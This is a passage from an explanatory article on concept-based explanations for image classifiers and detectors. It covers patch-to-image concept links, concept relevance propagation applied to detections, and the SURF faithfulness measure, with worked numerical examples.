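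The links also help name the latents. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, a later latent represents only what the earlier ones leave out, so its vector may not match any word's vector closely. For "leatherback turtle", the vector might represent the leathery shell but not the turtle. *CFM* adds the vectors of a latent's parents to its own before searching for the nearest word.

A linear classifier that uses *CFM*'s concepts is about as accurate as one that uses CLIP's own features. It scored 78.9% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for the classifier using CLIP's features. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the scores were 55.4% and 55.1%. At least for recognising scenes, patch concepts keep nearly all the information a linear classifier uses. This doesn't show that each concept has one meaning, since a set of blended concepts could preserve the same information.

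### Linking parts to whole images

A patch may show a kerb, a crossing or a car, but no single patch shows a street. Benou and Riklin Raviv therefore connect their two autoencoders with a matrix *C*, which predicts the image-level latents from the patch-level ones:

$$z_{G,\mathrm{app}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(C\,\bar{z}_L + b)$$

Here *z̄<sub>L</sub>* holds the strength of each patch-level latent, pooled over the photograph, and *b* is a constant offset. Suppose the row of *C* for "street" has 0.5 for "crossing", 0.3 for "car" and zeros elsewhere. If the pooled strengths are 2 and 4 and the offset is −0.2, the predicted strength of "street" is 1 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2. The entries can't be negative and most are zero, so each image-level concept has a short list of components. Training takes three stages:

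1. Train the two autoencoders separately.
2. Freeze them and train *C*, so that the predicted latents match the real ones and can rebuild the image-level vector.
3. Adjust the patch-level autoencoder to improve these predictions, then *C* again, and repeat until neither changes much.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the links on PartImageNet, which lists the parts of 11 broad categories, such as a bird's head, body, wing, foot and tail. They picked the image-level latent that best matched each category and the patch-level latent that best matched each part, then checked which pairs *C* connected. They compared *C* with the co-occurrence method from their user study.

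| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| Learned matrix | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |

The published figures are consistent with 40 true links. If that total is right, co-occurrence found 25 of them and reported five false links, while the learned matrix found about 36 and reported four false links. The learned matrix was therefore clearly better at finding links, though the test is small.

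Most of the improvement came from the third training stage. Without it, recall was 0.675 (27 of 40 links). The advantage was also smaller with TopK autoencoders, where F1 was 0.751 for the learned matrix and 0.697 for co-occurrence. Because the third stage changes the patch-level latents to fit the links, the method partly creates the structure it detects. But it had no access to the part labels, so its agreement with them still counts as evidence.

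PartImageNet contains only single-object photographs. Crowded scenes may be harder because the method pools patch strengths over the whole photograph before it applies *C*. If nearly every cow stands in a field, "grass" helps to predict "cow" and can be linked to it, even though the two never share a patch. The sparsity of *C* helps prevent this mistake only if the cow's own parts predict "cow" well enough without "grass". The patch-by-patch comparison in *CFM* is less prone to it.

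Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested whether the links affect predictions. They fed the image-level latents to a linear classifier, which scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 54.5% on Places365. Then they switched off one patch-level latent inside the outline of the matching part and passed the change through *C* to the classifier. For "snake body", this lowered the probability of the predicted class by 16.7 percentage points on average. Switching off the same latent outside the outline had much less effect, and switching off random latents had almost none.

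This shows that the classifier built on the latents responds to the right parts in the right places. It is weaker evidence about CLIP, because the change passes through *C*, not CLIP's own layers. The links also depend on clean latents, because nobody could interpret the link for a patch-level latent that mixes wheels and kerbs.

### Explaining one detection at a time

An explanation that lists everything in the scene can be confusing even if its concepts are perfectly separated. In a photograph of a horse jumping a hurdle, the most active concept may respond to the rider, and that concept would poorly explain why the network detected a horse.

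Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, avoid this by starting from one detected object and working backwards. They extend concept relevance propagation, which separated the Northern Flicker's "red spot" from its "dots", to networks that locate objects:

1. Choose one box, such as the one labelled "horse", and take its class score as the total relevance. Set the relevance of every other output to zero.
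2. Pass the relevance back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed.
3. Add up the relevance in each channel of a chosen layer. Each channel counts as one concept.
4. To locate a concept, continue backwards from that channel alone until the relevance reaches the pixels.

In its basic form, the rule for step 2 is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

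where *R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance of unit *j*, *z<sub>ij</sub>* is what unit *i* contributed to it, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the total of all contributions. Suppose a unit with relevance 8 received 3 from a "mane" channel and 1 from a "hoof" channel. They get 6 and 2. A "rider" channel that contributed nothing to the horse's score gets nothing, however active it was.

To test this, Dreyer and colleagues ranked the channels by relevance or by activation, switched them off in order, and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. They tested 100 predictions in each of four networks, two that detect objects and two that label every pixel. Every version of relevance they tried beat activation in all four networks. An ordinary gradient did as well as relevance or better in two of them, so the main gain comes from scoring channels for one specific prediction rather than from the rule used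 to compute relevance.

Relevance also shortened the explanation, but it was still too long for most viewers. With the most compact version, 80% of the relevance fell on 18% to 42% of the channels, depending on the network, compared with 44% to 68% for activation. In a layer of 512 channels, 18% is about 90 concepts, almost three times the maximum of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

Channels are also imperfect concepts. One channel in YOLOv6, a detector trained on COCO, responded to a wavy texture in blankets when it detected beds, in feathers when it detected birds, and in water when it detected boats. The method could use learned directions instead of channels, but Dreyer and colleagues did not test this.

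Starting from a box makes it possible to measure how much a prediction depends on the object's surroundings. The context score of a concept is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, averaged over many detections. It ranges from 0, when the concept lies entirely on the object, to 1, when it lies entirely in the background. Computing this share from activation maps instead of relevance overstates it. A channel for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in the picture, so for any one giraffe, the others count as background.

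The researchers checked the context scores by altering the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measuring how much each concept's relevance changed. The scores correlated with these changes at 0.80 and 0.71 for the two detectors, and at 0.55 and 0.68 for the other two networks.

The scores revealed several dependencies that heatmaps alone might not have shown. For example, YOLOv6 relied on dog concepts to detect frisbees. In one photograph, it no longer detected the frisbee after the researchers painted over the dog. Across many photographs with both a dog and a frisbee, switching off the dog concepts lowered the frisbee score by about 6%. The score hardly changed in photographs without a dog, so it is unlikely that the "dog" channels were really responding to frisbees.

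Surfboards and people showed a similar dependence, but switching off person concepts weakened surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard concepts weakened person detections. In the training photographs, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, while only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Here the person and surfboard concepts stay separate, so the explanation shows how much one contributes to detecting the other. A concept discovery method might have merged them into one concept.

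A 6% drop is modest, and relying on context isn't always a fault, since a leaping dog is good evidence for a frisbee. The method is also more limited for an image classifier, which gives one "taxi" score for the whole photograph. The backward pass can leave out an irrelevant dog, but it can't explain two taxis separately.

### Whether clearer concepts are truer to the classifier

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that most evidence linking the concepts in an explanation to those a classifier uses is unreliable. For example, a viewer may assume that a classifier relies on wheels and bumpers because an explanation outlines them sharply.

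Some researchers object to tests that delete concepts, including the one used for HU-MCD. Hiding a concept's pixels, or setting its strength to zero, may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. It also produces inputs unlike any in the training data, on which the network can behave erratically. If accuracy collapses after the wheels are hidden, the cause may be the unnatural hole in the picture rather than the loss of the wheels. The same objection applies to switching off channels in a detector, though the comparison between frisbee photographs with and without dogs partly answers it.

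Kumar and Ahuja instead test whether a person could work out the classifier's scores from the explanation. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies the strength of each concept by its stated importance for a class and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k$$

Here *h* is the photograph's activation vector, *P(h; V<sub>i</sub>)<sub>k</sub>* is the strength of concept *k* for class *i*, and *α<sub>i,k</sub>* is that concept's importance. If "bodywork" has strength 2 and importance 3, and "wheel" has strength 1 and importance 2, the explanation gives a taxi score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. If the classifier's real score is 10, the error is 2.

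SURF averages this error over all classes and photographs. It also converts the scores to probabilities and measures how much probability the explanation puts on the wrong classes. If the classifier gives "taxi" 0.9 and "bus" 0.1, while the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3, even though the classifier and the explanation both put "taxi" first.

As a check, Kumar and Ahuja took a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the classifier's own last layer, and gradually replaced it with random numbers. SURF's error in the probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862 when the importances were random, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. The measure that came with ICE still gave a perfect score with random importances because it does not use importances. Another older measure, which trains a small network to fill in what the explanation lacks, gave a completely random explanation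 a higher score than the perfect one.

They then applied SURF to seven discovery methods. The table shows five of them, each with five concepts per class, on a ResNet50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech 101.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Error in scores | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
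| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |

With five concepts, HU-MCD was slightly more faithful than MCD, so its clearer concepts did not reduce faithfulness. As the number of concepts grew, MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD. This matters because HU-MCD's own experiments used between 11 and 20 concepts per class.

Even the best result leaves about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but their test, SURF, demands more than some of the methods were designed to do. Most find a class's concepts using only photographs of that class, whereas SURF also requires those concepts to predict the class's score for every other photograph. For example, concepts found in pictures of taxis have to yield the right taxi score for a picture of a dog. A sparse autoencoder has an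 advantage on this test because it learns one dictionary from all the classes.

SURF also excludes the leftover part of MCD and HU-MCD, which completes the class score but has no meaning that can be shown to a viewer. Excluding it is reasonable when the goal is to measure how much the visible concepts explain.

The sparse autoencoder's lead in this benchmark does not make it the best method in general. Nobody judged whether its latents were recognisable, and MCD predicted the attributes of CelebA faces with lower error. Caltech 101 and CelebA are also single-object datasets, so the benchmark doesn't show which method is most faithful in crowded scenes. Location may matter more there. In an earlier version of the work, Kumar and colleagues added information about where in the image each concept tends to occur, and this made every method they tried more faithful.

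Objects borrowed from another network may not match the patterns the classifier uses, and better outlines can hide the mismatch. SAM learned from masks annotated by people, and Grobrügge and colleagues credit this for how easily viewers told HU-MCD's concepts apart. But the classifier never learned from those masks. If it recognises taxis by yellow paint reflected in wet road, SAM will cut along the bottom of the car and put the paint and the road in separate segments. Viewers will recognise both concepts, but neither will be the pattern the classifier uses. Mask R-CNN similarly brings in COCO's categories, and DINO's similarities affect which patches *CFM* treats as alike.

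MCD's advantage with larger numbers of concepts would fit this explanation, since its patches don't have to follow object boundaries. It could also have other causes, such as the small segments that HU-MCD discards. One could test this by running HU-MCD twice on the same street scenes, once with SAM's segments and once with segments of the same sizes placed without regard to objects. If both versions predicted the classifier's scores equally well, the object boundaries would help the viewer but wouldn't make the concepts describe the classifier any better.
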